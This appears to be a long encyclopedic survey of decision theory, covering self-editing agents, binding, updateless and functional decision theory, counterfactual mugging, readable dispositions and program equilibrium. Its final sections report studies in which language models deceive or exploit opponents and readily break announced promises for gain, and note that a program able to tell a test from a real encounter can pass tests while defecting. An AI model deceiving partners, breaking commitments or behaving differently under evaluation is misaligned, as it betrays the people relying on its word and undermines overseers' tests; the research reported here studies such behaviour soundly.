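Their first theorem assumes that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends only on the behaviour it leads to. A world that punishes agents for walking east is fair, since an agent can walk in another direction. A world that punishes them for running on a certain chip is unfair. For any policy that includes a self-edit, there is another that produces the same behaviour without one. For example, a robot that plans to rewire itself with a soldering iron could instead pretend to use the iron and then act as the rewired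 robot would. In a fair world the two policies are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to edit itself.

Unlike Everitt and colleagues' model, this one can include predictors, because a predictor that responds only to how an agent would behave is fair. But an agent that makes all its decisions in one calculation has no later decisions to trust, so the theorem does not satisfy the Vingean principle. Such an agent is also unrealistic, since no agent could plan for every possible situation.

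In the earlier version, UDT 1.0, the agent chooses its response to each situation separately. This is more realistic, but the agent's responses may be poorly coordinated. In one example, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again, knowing that this is its second turn. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability *p* to having pressed green the first time, green is worth $10 × *p* and red is worth $5 × (1 − *p*). It will press red if *p* is below one third, although pressing green twice is the best plan. An agent with this problem has a reason to edit itself so that it chooses whole policies.

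To get a result for UDT 1.0, Demski and colleagues first simply assume that the agent never makes mistakes of this kind. They are not satisfied with that proof, because the agent's trust in itself comes straight from the assumption that its own decisions are good. Their main theorem uses five assumptions instead:

1. Making an edit is worth the same as pretending to make it while already being disposed to respond as the edit would require.
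2. Each edit changes the agent's response to exactly one other situation, and cannot lead to more edits.
3. The agent expects the best response in that other situation to be worth at least as much as it would if the agent already knew which response it was.
4. The response that the agent will choose there on its own is also the one that fits best with what it does now.
5. The agent knows that it will choose by UDT 1.0, but need not know what it will choose.

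Under the first two assumptions, an edit achieves only what fixing one later response would achieve. Under the other three, the agent expects to choose the best response anyway, so it never strictly prefers to edit itself. This theorem does satisfy the Vingean principle, because the agent's trust in its later choices is based on how it will make them.

Some of these assumptions are hard to accept. The fourth rules out the problem with the buttons. Demski and colleagues compare the third to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and concede that it comes close to breaking the Vingean principle. The proof also needs an agent that can assign probabilities to its own probability judgments, which is hard to do without contradiction. Demski and colleagues present all their results as mathematical sketches.

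UDT tells an agent to follow the plan that looked best from its starting point. This is a problem for an agent with limited time to think, whose first beliefs may be almost arbitrary because it has not yet worked out what follows from what it knows. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to defer to its later, better-considered beliefs whenever that would be an advantage. They suggest conditions that might make this possible, but give no proof.

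They think the limit on edits in the second assumption could be much looser, but they expect some limit to remain for agents that learn from experience. Such an agent can try a temporary edit and see how well it works, but it cannot test a permanent one this way because it will never have seen all the consequences.

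## Choosing as one would have committed oneself to choose

An updateless agent has little reason to edit itself, because it already does what it would have bound itself to do. An agent that follows CDT or EDT lacks this feature and can do very badly if it cannot bind itself. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) argues that the agent's rule of choice is not to blame for this.

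One of their examples is Satan's apple. Satan cuts an apple in half, then cuts one of the halves in half, and so on without end. He will offer Eve the first piece in a minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on. Within two minutes he will have offered her every piece. Eve values each piece at its size, so the first is worth 1/2 to her and the second 1/4. But if she takes infinitely many pieces, she must leave the Garden of Eden, an outcome she values at −10.

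Suppose Eve thinks that taking one piece has no bearing on whether she takes the others. If she is going to take infinitely many of the others, refusing the first piece won't save her home. If she is going to take only finitely many, one more does no harm. Either way she gains 1/2 by taking the first piece, and the same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she takes them all under both CDT and EDT. The pieces add up to 1, so she ends up with −9. If she had stopped after *n* pieces, she would have had 1 − 1/2^*n* and kept her home.

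Eve's preferences never change, and she makes no obvious mistake about any single piece. In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek compare agents like her to people with circular preferences, because a trader could keep taking money from either.

If Eve could bind herself when Satan offers the first piece, she would settle on some finite number of pieces and stop there. Arntzenius and his co-authors therefore saw nothing wrong with her reasoning, writing that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind."

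### The Binding Principle

Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, turns this defence into a general rule, the Binding Principle. Under this principle, counterintuitive results do not count against a theory of choice if they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Arntzenius and colleagues did not state the rule explicitly, but one of them told Meacham that it was his view. By the same rule, the traveller's death in the desert would not count against CDT, since a CDT agent who could bind herself to pay would do so before the driver read her face.

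The principle also affects disputes such as the one over Newcomb's problem, where people who take one box often ask those who take both why they aren't rich. One answer is that EDT agents also end up poor in some cases. If both boxes are transparent, for example, they take both, so the predictor leaves them only $1,000.

Arntzenius gave another such case in 2008. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. A CDT agent ignores the prediction because it has no effect on the game, so she bets on the Yankees every time and expects to finish $7 ahead. An EDT agent reasons that if she is going to win, she would rather win $2, and if she is going to lose, she would rather lose $1. She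 therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and expects to finish $7 behind.

An EDT agent who could bind herself in advance would avoid both losses, so under the Binding Principle neither case counts against EDT. But the principle does not excuse CDT in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, a CDT agent sees no point in binding herself, so she still takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

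The principle helps CDT more in a story about a man who knows Death has predicted whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will be waiting for him there. Whichever city he chooses, CDT then favours the other. Suppose he starts halfway between them, an hour's walk from each, with five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still outside. He walks towards Aleppo until he starts to expect Death there, turns back towards Damascus, and soon turns round again. He wastes four hours, as he could have foreseen. He would bind himself to walk in one direction if he could, so by the principle, his wasted afternoon does not count against CDT.

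Meacham rejects the principle. He compares it to defending CDT by supposing that the man can choose his city by tossing a coin that Death cannot predict. The coin would give him an even chance of living, but it would also make this a different problem. Likewise, Eve would be fine if she could bind herself, but she would then have more options and so face a different problem. She would also be fine if she were omniscient, but nobody would excuse a theory's bad advice to ordinary people because omniscient agents would escape it.

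A weaker principle is more plausible, namely that it is unfair to hold a bad result against any one rule if no rule could avoid it without binding. Meacham accepts this, but points out that some rules keep Eve in the garden. A defender of CDT can still claim that those rules require irrational acts, but she will need another argument for that claim.

### Cohesive decision theory

Under one such rule, an agent chooses as she would have wanted to bind herself to choose. Meacham called this committal decision theory in 2009 and later renamed it cohesive decision theory.

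The theory ranks comprehensive strategies. A comprehensive strategy prescribes an act for every decision problem, where a problem consists of the agent's beliefs, her desires and the acts open to her. The value of a strategy *S* is:

CoEU(*S*) = Σ *ic*(*w* : *S*) × *iu*(*w*)

The sum runs over every way *w* the world might be. The term *iu*(*w*) is the value of *w* according to the agent's initial desires, and *ic*(*w* : *S*) is the probability of *w*, according to her initial beliefs, if she follows *S*. This probability can be causal or evidential, so the theory has a causal and an evidential version. The agent does whatever the best strategy prescribes for the problem she is in.

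A traveller who follows this theory pays the driver, because a strategy that includes paying looked better at the start than one without it. Unlike McClennen's resolute agent, she doesn't need to have made a plan in the desert, or even to have thought about drivers before. Eve has no best strategy, since stopping one piece later is always slightly better, so Meacham assumes that in such cases an agent may settle for a strategy that is good enough.

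Under this theory, people still act on what they learn. Someone who sees rain takes an umbrella, because the best strategy includes taking one when she believes it is raining. Her observations determine which part of the strategy applies to her, but they do not change how she ranks strategies.

Her initial beliefs are harder to define. They could be the first beliefs she ever had, but it seems odd to give an infant's beliefs such authority. Meacham also suggests the beliefs she ought to have had with no evidence at all, or the initial beliefs of an ideal person in her situation. In another version of the theory, she uses her present desires and her present estimate of what her initial beliefs might have been.

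Several people asked Meacham why anyone should choose by her earlier beliefs when she has since improved on them. He replies that this objection begs the question if it assumes that a reasonable act is one with the highest expected value by present beliefs, which he disputes. He would judge the theory by its verdicts on particular cases, and admits that some of these are awkward. In one, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but believes she will drink if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory implies that she should go. This advice has the same fault as the possibilist's advice to Professor Procrastinate, because it takes no account of what she will probably do there.

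### Counterfactual mugging

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) is very similar. A UDT agent ranks policies by its original probabilities, whereas a CDT or EDT agent first updates its probabilities on what it has seen.

The standard test of the difference is a case called counterfactual mugging. Omega, an honest and very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000 only if it predicts that you would have paid $100 on tails. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for the $100. Omega now tells you that the coin landed tails.

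Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying costs you $100, and you know that you won't get the $10,000 whatever you do.

CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay once they learn that the coin landed tails, although both would have bound themselves to pay if asked early enough. As when they edit themselves, a CDT agent will bind itself only before Omega scans it, and an EDT agent will do so at any time until it learns how the coin landed. A UDT agent pays after tails whether or not it ever had the chance to bind itself.

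Paying Omega is harder to defend than paying the driver. The traveller survived because she was willing to pay, whereas if the coin lands tails, you have gained nothing from your willingness. Gauthier's test for single commitments compares keeping a commitment with never having made it, so it implies that the traveller should pay but you should keep your $100.

UDT also differs from Gauthier's test when a good bargain turns out badly. Suppose the traveller learns in town that paying would now lead to something worse than dying in the desert. Gauthier's test lets her keep the money, but under UDT she has to judge the policy of paying as it looked before she knew this. If the driver would take only someone who would pay whatever happened, and such disasters are rare, then under UDT she should still pay, because that policy replaced certain death with a small risk of something worse.

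The same is true of threats that fail. Suppose Alice has warned Bob that she will hunt him down if he steals from her, and he steals something small. Chasing him would harm her more than the theft did, so on Gauthier's test she should let him go. Under UDT she should chase him, as long as people who know she would do so rarely steal from her.

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, usually recommends the same choices as UDT, and people often use its name for the whole family of theories. Like a timeless decision-maker, an FDT agent chooses as if it were determining what its decision procedure outputs everywhere. To compare its options, it has to suppose that a fixed calculation had come out differently, as if 7 × 8 had been 54. Theorists call such suppositions logical counterfactuals, and no account of how to reason from them is generally accepted. Dai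 has given this as his reason for not endorsing FDT as the best current theory. He thinks ordinary conditional probabilities, like those an EDT agent uses, may be enough.

### Whether a timeless agent pays the driver

Yudkowsky's earlier theory, timeless decision theory (TDT), is harder to classify. LessWrong users have disagreed about whether a traveller who follows it would pay.

Those who think she would not pay point out that TDT, unlike UDT, lets her take account of what she has seen. She knows she is in town, so she has already had her ride, whatever her decision procedure outputs now. An output of "pay" would cost her $100 and gain her nothing.

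Those who think a follower of TDT would pay the driver argue that TDT compares whole agents from the start, rather than different acts by an agent already in town. An agent who would not pay never gets to town, so she cannot keep the money there. But a person can hear that Omega's coin landed tails and still keep her $100. On this reading, a follower of TDT would pay the driver but not Omega.

This reading works only if the driver never makes mistakes. Suppose he misjudges one traveller in a hundred, and death is again worth −$1,000,000. In the desert, the expected cost of a policy of paying is 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,099, compared with $990,000 for a policy of refusing. But a few travellers who would refuse now reach town, and once there they can save $100 by walking away. The case then has the same structure as counterfactual mugging. An agent pays in both cases if it ignores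 what it has seen, and in neither if it takes that into account. The LessWrong user who had drawn the contrast accepted this point. His critic added that he could find no definition of TDT exact enough to show which kind of agent it describes.

### Reasons to choose this way

Someone who is not already updateless will see paying Omega as throwing away $100. She could still come to accept the policy for any of four reasons, but they do not all apply to the same cases.

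An agent who knows that she may one day meet Omega, or some other predictor she hasn't thought of, can commit now to acting as she would have wanted to commit herself to act. An agent following almost any decision theory could see the benefit of this, but what she commits to will depend on the theory and beliefs she starts with, as Son of CDT illustrates.

Alternatively, she might care about what happens in worlds other than her own. If she thinks the world where the coin landed heads also exists, or wants things to go well there even if it doesn't exist, then giving up $100 here for $10,000 there is a good exchange.

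She might also suspect that the coin landed heads and that she is in a simulation Omega is running to find out whether she would pay on tails. If the probability of this is *s*, the expected value of paying is *s* × $10,000 − (1 − *s*) × $100, which is positive whenever *s* is above about 1%. This reasoning requires her to care about the person outside the simulation who will get the money. It also requires Omega to tell the simulated person that the coin landed tails when it did not, although the example describes Omega as honest.

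Finally, she might accept UDT because she rejects every other theory. She may dislike CDT because it implies taking both boxes, and EDT because it implies paying the predictor who writes about termites. She may also distrust all attempts to work out how likely one is to be a simulation. But she would still not know which prior probabilities to use, and she cannot get definite advice from UDT without them.

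The differences show up when an agent comes into existence already facing a problem, with no earlier chance to commit itself. Suppose Omega switches on a new program just after the coin has landed tails, explains the rules and asks for $100. The program could reason that it would have committed itself to paying if it had existed earlier, but if it treats that as a reason to pay, it is already choosing as an updateless agent. A program that doesn't choose this way could still have a reason to pay if it cares about other worlds or suspects that it is in a simulation.

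Omega can make the problem harder by replacing the coin with a fact of arithmetic. It might ask for $100 if the trillionth digit of pi is odd and, if the digit is even, give $10,000 to those who would have paid had it been odd. An agent that committed itself to paying before it learned the digit can pay because of that commitment. But if an agent has known since it was created that the digit is odd, it never expected to profit from paying. It could justify paying by caring about logically impossible worlds, or by choosing with probabilities that treat a known falsehood as possible, but few people would find either attractive.

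### One general commitment

In the blog post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, online by early July 2026, Elias Schmied tries to keep the advice of these theories without claiming that it is rational to pay Omega. In one of his examples, a blackmailer can predict what you will do. He can threaten to release an embarrassing secret unless you pay him $100, but making the threat costs him a little, so he makes it only if he predicts that you will pay. Everyone agrees that you should commit yourself in advance to refuse, if you can. Schmied suggests doing this for all such cases at once, by committing yourself now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself to do. He invites readers to make this "great commitment" on the count of three.

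On this proposal, the traveller at the cash machine can agree that paying is irrational and still pay, out of something like loyalty to her past self. Decision theorists would study which acts are rational, and "commitment theorists" would study what the great commitment covers. Schmied claims that people can make the commitment by thought alone, just as someone can tell herself at night to get up early and then do it even when she doesn't feel like it.

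The comparison with getting up early is not very reassuring, because people break such resolutions as well as keep them, and they rarely have much at stake. The toxin puzzle is a better test. Someone who had made the great commitment would drink the toxin, because she would have wanted to bind herself to drink it in order to win the billionaire's million. Kavka and many others think ordinary people could not form even that one intention, but Schmied needs them to be able to form it together with countless others.

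The commitment is also not strictly binding. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks it uncontroversial that you should bind yourself to take one box if you can do so before the prediction, but he adds that this would turn your later self into an "automaton" that carries out the plan without deciding anything. The person Schmied describes still has to decide, so she needs a motive that will last. Loyalty may be one, but someone who would pay $100 to be loyal is no longer purely selfish. MacIntosh's proposal that the traveller change her desires had the same problem.

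Schmied calls the commitment tautologically good because it covers only what it would be good to have committed oneself to. This does not show that making it is worth the effort, or that a person will apply it correctly. When one reader worried about locking in a mistake, Schmied answered that the commitment is deliberately vague, so anyone who later finds that it requires something crazy can decide they never meant that. But the traveller could decide the same about paying once she reaches the cash machine, and a driver who could read her face would know that she could.

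Yudkowsky objected that a CDT agent who made the commitment would become Son of CDT, not an FDT agent, because it would ignore any prediction based on its earlier self. Schmied replied that this hardly matters for humans, since nobody has predicted them closely enough to tell the two kinds of agent apart. Dai did not want to concede that people should make their future selves irrational, because there was still hope of a theory on which it is always right to do what is rational.

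Schmied agrees with Dai more than the post suggests, and offers the proposal mainly as a starting point for people who find FDT absurd. *Decision theory and metaphysics*, which summarizes the post's series, argues that the full view makes no sense without certain metaphysical claims, and that those claims are true.

### The bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill devised a case in which FDT's advice looks absurd. In Schmied's version, you are the last person in the universe and must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the right-hand box will cover your living room in glitter, which you will spend hours cleaning up. The left-hand box contains a live bomb, and if you take it, you will burn slowly to death. Omega, who is long dead, put the bomb there because it predicted that you would take the right-hand box if you saw a bomb in the other. If it had predicted that you would take the left-hand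 box, it would have left that box empty. Omega gets such a prediction wrong once in a trillion trillion times.

According to FDT, you should take the left-hand box, even though it contains the bomb. Suppose you would pay $100 to avoid the cleaning. A policy of taking the right-hand box will almost certainly cost you the equivalent of $100, while a policy of taking the left-hand box carries a one in a trillion trillion risk of death. The left-hand policy is better unless avoiding such a death is worth more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars to you. People take far greater risks to save less than $100 when they drive to a cheaper shop.

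But you can see the bomb, so you know for certain that one box will kill you and the other won't, and you are no longer comparing a nuisance with a tiny risk. You will also never meet another predictor, so a reputation for firmness wouldn't help you. According to Schmied, MacAskill thinks the case refutes FDT, and Schwarz, who refereed the paper on FDT for a journal, calls this sort of recommendation "insane". The case resembles Parfit's story of the man who dies rather than hand over a coconut, except that FDT's defenders call the fatal act rational in its own right.

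Defenders often reply that someone who would take the left-hand box almost never sees a bomb in it. That is a good reason to want to be such a person, but it doesn't help someone who already sees the bomb. Some suggest that you are probably a simulation Omega is running to make its prediction, so taking the bomb saves the real you some cleaning. That would be a sensible reason to take it if you were a simulation, but the case does not specify that Omega predicts by simulation, and defenders still have to say what the real person should do.

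Another reply is that your choice determines what Omega predicted, without changing the past. If you take the left-hand box, Omega almost certainly predicted this and left the box empty, so the scene in front of you is almost certainly not real. Schmied is sympathetic but points out that this is a large metaphysical claim. Anyone who trusts what she sees will reject it, and in the example what she sees is real by stipulation.

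A real person could reasonably doubt the story instead. Suppose that, before seeing the boxes, you thought there was a one in 10,000 chance that Omega's predictions are no better than coin tosses. A policy of taking the left-hand box would then carry a risk of about one in 20,000 of burning to death. If avoiding that death is worth more than $2 million to you, even an updateless agent with your beliefs should take the glitter. Someone unsure which theory of choice is correct has a similar reason to take the glitter, because she would lose only an afternoon by taking it if FDT is right, but would lose her life by taking the bomb if FDT is wrong. These are good reasons to expect that no sensible person would ever take the bomb, but they don't answer MacAskill's objection to the theory, since he stipulates how accurate Omega is.

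Schmied tells the story from the point of view of someone who has made the great commitment. The character weeps, argues with herself and reaches for the glitter, but finds that she cannot betray her past self and takes the bomb. The story makes her behaviour easier to imagine, but Schmied says that whether anyone could really do this is an empirical question. One reader replied that he would pay a few hundred dollars for the sake of his past self but would not burn to death for it.

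MacAskill suggests applying CDT separately to acts, rules, dispositions and anything else one might evaluate. On that view, the best disposition can be to take the left-hand box even when the right act is to take the other one. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran similarly thinks that CDT is right about which act is rational and FDT is right about which procedure for choosing is rational. Schmied objects that MacAskill's approach fails when Omega uses a digit of pi, because once you know the digit, no disposition you could evaluate has any chance of earning the $10,000. People who don't want to pay Omega in that case won't consider this a failure.

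## How others' ability to read a disposition changes its worth

Omega almost never misjudges anyone, but a driver who reads faces will sometimes leave behind a traveller who would have paid, or give a ride to one who won't. The more often he makes these mistakes, the less a traveller gains by being someone who pays.

### A driver who makes mistakes

Suppose the driver judges each traveller correctly with probability *p*, takes the ones he expects to pay and leaves the rest. Let *V* be the value of a rescue to the traveller and *c* the fare, and count being left in the desert as 0. A traveller who would pay gets a lift only when he judges her correctly, so she can expect *p*(*V* − *c*). A traveller who would not pay gets one only when he is wrong, but it costs her nothing, so she can expect (1 − *p*)*V*. Being a payer is better when:

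*p*(*V* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)*V*, or *p* > *V*/(2*V* − *c*)

If the rescue is worth $1,000,000 and the fare is $100, *p* has to exceed 0.500025, so a driver who predicts barely better than chance is good enough. If the rescue is worth only $150, because another car will probably come along soon, he has to be right more than 75% of the time.

The formula assumes that the driver judges both kinds of traveller equally well. If he picks up a payer with probability *a* and a non-payer with probability *b*, being a payer is better when (*a* − *b*)*V* > *ac*. If he trusts everybody or nobody, *a* equals *b*, so travellers have no reason to be trustworthy.

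Ordinary people are poor at spotting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies in which more than 24,000 people judged, without training or equipment, whether someone was lying. On average, they correctly identified 61% of true statements and 47% of lies. A driver with the same skill would take 61% of honest travellers and 53% of liars. If the fare were $100, a traveller who would pay would do better on average than one who wouldn't whenever the rescue was worth more than about $760. The traveller can therefore have a reason to become trustworthy even if the driver is not an expert at reading faces. But this reason depends on the driver acting on slight suspicions, and a kind driver might take everybody.

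This calculation gives only the value of being a payer, which Parfit never disputed.

### A population of partly readable people

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier considered a population in which everyone judges everyone else, whereas in the desert only the driver has to judge anyone. Constrained and straightforward maximizers meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. A player who exploits a cooperative partner gets 1, and the partner gets 0. Each player gets *C* if both cooperate and *N* if neither does, with *C* larger than *N*.

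Three more quantities describe the population. A share *r* of its members are constrained maximizers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *m*, and otherwise both get *N*. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, she takes him for someone like herself and gets exploited with probability *e*. The expected payoffs are then:

Constrained: *N* + *rm*(*C* − *N*) − (1 − *r*)*eN*

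Straightforward: *N* + *re*(1 − *N*)

Both start from *N*. The constrained maximizer gains *C* − *N* whenever she finds a partner and loses *N* whenever she is fooled, while the straightforward maximizer gains 1 − *N* whenever he fools someone. Being constrained is better when:

*m*/*e* > (1 − *N*)/(*C* − *N*) + (1 − *r*)*N*/(*r*(*C* − *N*))

If *C* is 2/3 and *N* is 1/3, the right-hand side is 1 + 1/*r*. The chance of mutual recognition must then be more than three times the chance of being exploited if half the population is constrained, and more than eleven times if only one person in ten is. Even with hardly any cheats, it must be more than twice as large. Constrained maximizers can therefore do well among people like themselves but badly if they are rare.

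### Binmore's objection

The game theorist Ken Binmore, in *Playing Fair* (1994), called this sort of reasoning the transparent disposition fallacy. It assumes that people can commit themselves to a disposition and that others can see which one they have. Binmore doubted both assumptions. He also argued that if both were true, people would be playing a larger game instead of the prisoner's dilemma. They would be choosing dispositions, and each player's choice would affect what the other does. Cooperation can be rational in that game under ordinary game theory, without any new account of rationality.

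This is a good objection to using the formula as proof that cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma is rational, but a weaker one to the formula itself, which is just an analysis of the larger game. Gauthier could also reply that people do play the larger game, since they deal with others who form opinions of their character.

Mimicry is a more practical worry. People who looked honest but cheated would do best of all, so they might spread until an honest face meant nothing. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that honesty is hard to fake because guilt and sympathy show in people's faces and voices in ways they cannot fully control. Checking a stranger also takes effort. When almost everyone is honest, few people bother to check and cheats prosper, but once cheats are common, checking becomes worthwhile and honest people find each other again. Frank therefore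 expected honest people and cheats to coexist, and people to read one another better than chance but far from perfectly.

### How well people read strangers

Frank tested this with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). They put strangers in groups of three and gave them 30 minutes to talk. Each person then played a single prisoner's dilemma in private with each of the other two, and predicted what each partner would do. A player got $3 for exploiting a cooperative partner, $2 if both cooperated, $1 if neither did and nothing if exploited. These are Gauthier's payoffs multiplied by three.

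People cooperated about 74% of the time. Participants who predicted that someone would cooperate were right 81% of the time, and those who predicted a defection were right 57% of the time. Random guesses of cooperation would have been right 74% of the time, and random guesses of defection 26%, so participants had learned something from the conversation. However, by these figures about 76% of all predictions were correct, which is hardly better than participants would have done by predicting that everyone would cooperate.

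The figures also imply that participants expected cooperation from about 89% of cooperators and 60% of defectors. If two cooperators judge each other independently, they will recognise each other about 79% of the time, so *m* is only about 1.3 times *e*. With 74% of the population constrained, Gauthier's condition requires a ratio of about 2.4. On this rough estimate, people do not read strangers well enough for constraint to be advantageous in his model. The estimate may understate this ability, since some defectors may have been constrained maximizers who distrusted their partners.

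If the driver can read dispositions with the same skill, the traveller should want to be someone who pays, provided the rescue is worth more than about $310. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma requires much more accurate reading, because a successful cheat earns 50% more than each member of an honest pair, whereas a traveller who cheats the driver saves only a tiny fraction of what the ride is worth.

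Later studies also found a modest ability to predict who will cooperate. In *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012) showed people recordings of a television game show in which contestants played a prisoner's dilemma for large sums. On average, viewers rated contestants who went on to cooperate as only 7 percentage points more likely to do so than those who did not. They rightly put more trust in contestants who had volunteered a promise.

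*Detecting the Trustworthiness of Novel Partners in Economic Exchange* (DeSteno, Breazeal, Frank and colleagues, 2012) compared strangers who talked face to face with strangers who exchanged typed messages. Those who met in person predicted each other's generosity more accurately, which the researchers traced to a combination of gestures that included crossing the arms and leaning away. People also expected less generosity from a robot when it made the same gestures, which supports the idea that they respond to visible cues. The robot had no disposition to reveal, so the result also shows that such cues can mislead.

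### Programs that read each other

A computer program can reveal much more than a face, because another program can read its code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004, using games in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's code and then makes a move. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others stay the same.

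The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players in a prisoner's dilemma submit this program, both programs cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, so neither player has a reason to switch.

Exact matching fails, though, if one programmer merely renames a variable or adds a comment. The two programs behave the same way but no longer match, so both defect. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, points out that any rewrite that preserves a program's behaviour has this effect. Players would have to agree on the exact text beforehand, so exact matching is of little use to strangers.

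Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe a more flexible program called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise it defects. As long as the proof system never proves anything false, nobody can exploit DupocBot.

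It is less obvious what happens when DupocBot meets a copy of itself, since each seems to be waiting for proof about the other. Löb's theorem, which made it hard for an agent to trust its successor's proofs, solves the problem here:

1. Take the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy".
2. If there is a short enough proof of this statement, the program will find it and cooperate, so the statement will be true.
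3. The proof system can establish step 2 by examining the code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself.
5. So a proof exists, both copies find it, and both cooperate.

The argument requires a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, and it works if the limit is high enough. Unlike exact matching, it can also work for programs with different texts.

Proofs about arbitrary programs are much harder to find. No general method can work out what every program will do, as Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. Glass recalls a 2013 tournament in which entrants submitted programs that could read each other's code. The programs analysed one another so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

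To serve as a commitment, code must also stay the same. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists several ways such commitments can fail, for example when the other side cannot inspect all of the code, or when the code's owner can change it after the inspection. A program that can edit itself would also have to show how it will handle later edits.

### Seeing only part of a program

Duclaux and colleagues make Binmore's doubt more precise with a proof about programs that get only partial information about each other. Suppose each player can always replace her program with one that looks the same to her opponent but makes a different move. Then, if players do not randomise between programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in a prisoner's dilemma means that both defect. Looking cooperative is therefore worthless if a program that defects can look the same, and so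 is passing a set of tests if the program can tell a test from a real encounter.

They also ran simulations with eight programs, including DupocBot, in which the more successful programs became more common. Each program received a signal about which of the eight it was facing. It cooperated only if the signal put the probability that its opponent was one it would cooperate with, if certain of the opponent's identity, above a threshold. The researchers varied this threshold and how much of the uncertainty about the opponent the signal removed.

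Cooperation appeared suddenly as the signal became more informative. When programs required 80% confidence to cooperate and the signal was based on how programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50% confidence could cooperate once the signal removed 14% of the uncertainty, while those that required certainty could cooperate only if the signal identified the other program exactly.

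These percentages apply to eight hand-picked programs and would change with a different set. Some of the outcomes also depend on an unproved assumption about how long certain proofs are. When the researchers made the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appeared at high levels of transparency, but no longer at a single threshold.

### Language models as readers

Large language models can interpret code without proving anything about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this on 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, asking models whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% of the time when they scrambled every name in the code. The models' task was narrower than the driver's, because they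 did not have to predict how a program would treat a reader who was reacting to it.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other. In each of ten stages, each copy saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far, then wrote a new program that could read the opponent's current code. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to use deception where it helped.

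Every kind of model scored best against the cooperative ones, though the others exploited them only moderately. The researchers then used the scores to simulate a population in which successful types spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, wholly cooperative and wholly deceptive populations were both stable. In a more complicated game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain score-maximisers took over.

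The effect of transparency is hard to isolate. After the first stage, the programs used their opponents' code much less and relied more on what had happened in earlier rounds. People and programs can keep cooperating in repeated games without reading anyone's disposition, so repetition may explain much of the result.

Glass wrote nine strategies in plain English instead of code and had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, apply them. In each round, the model read two strategies and applied the first to decide whether to split a sum equally with the second or keep it all. Mirror, which shared with exactly those strategies that would share with it, scored highest at 59.1. A strategy that always shared scored 48.1, and one that always kept everything came last with 40.4. Two other models, given the same strategies, each matched at least 96% of the original decisions.

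Glass chose payoffs that favour conditional sharing, since a share added about five times as much to the receiver's payoff as it took from the giver's. When Mirror met its own copy, sharing and keeping were equally consistent with its rule, and the judge chose sharing. The judge made every decision by applying the strategies' texts, so no strategy could depart from its own. The tournament therefore measured what a readable disposition is worth to an agent that is certain to keep it.

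### Language models as promisers

Experiments that leave models free to break their word have been less encouraging. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested models in six one-shot games, each played in two stages. First, a public announcement stated what each player intended to do. Each model then chose its move in private, with no penalty for departing from the announcement. The models readily broke these promises when they stood to gain. But the experimenters wrote the announcements, so the models might not have treated them as their own.

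In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic setting, in which a customer and a supplier agree on a series of catering deliveries. They tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all of the 162 negotiations ended in a contract. To study whether models keep contracts, the researchers then generated 180 contracts and ran 4,860 games in which one party had to carry out a contract over eleven weeks. In the games most relevant here, the other party was a program that kept its side of the contract unless the model broke it first.

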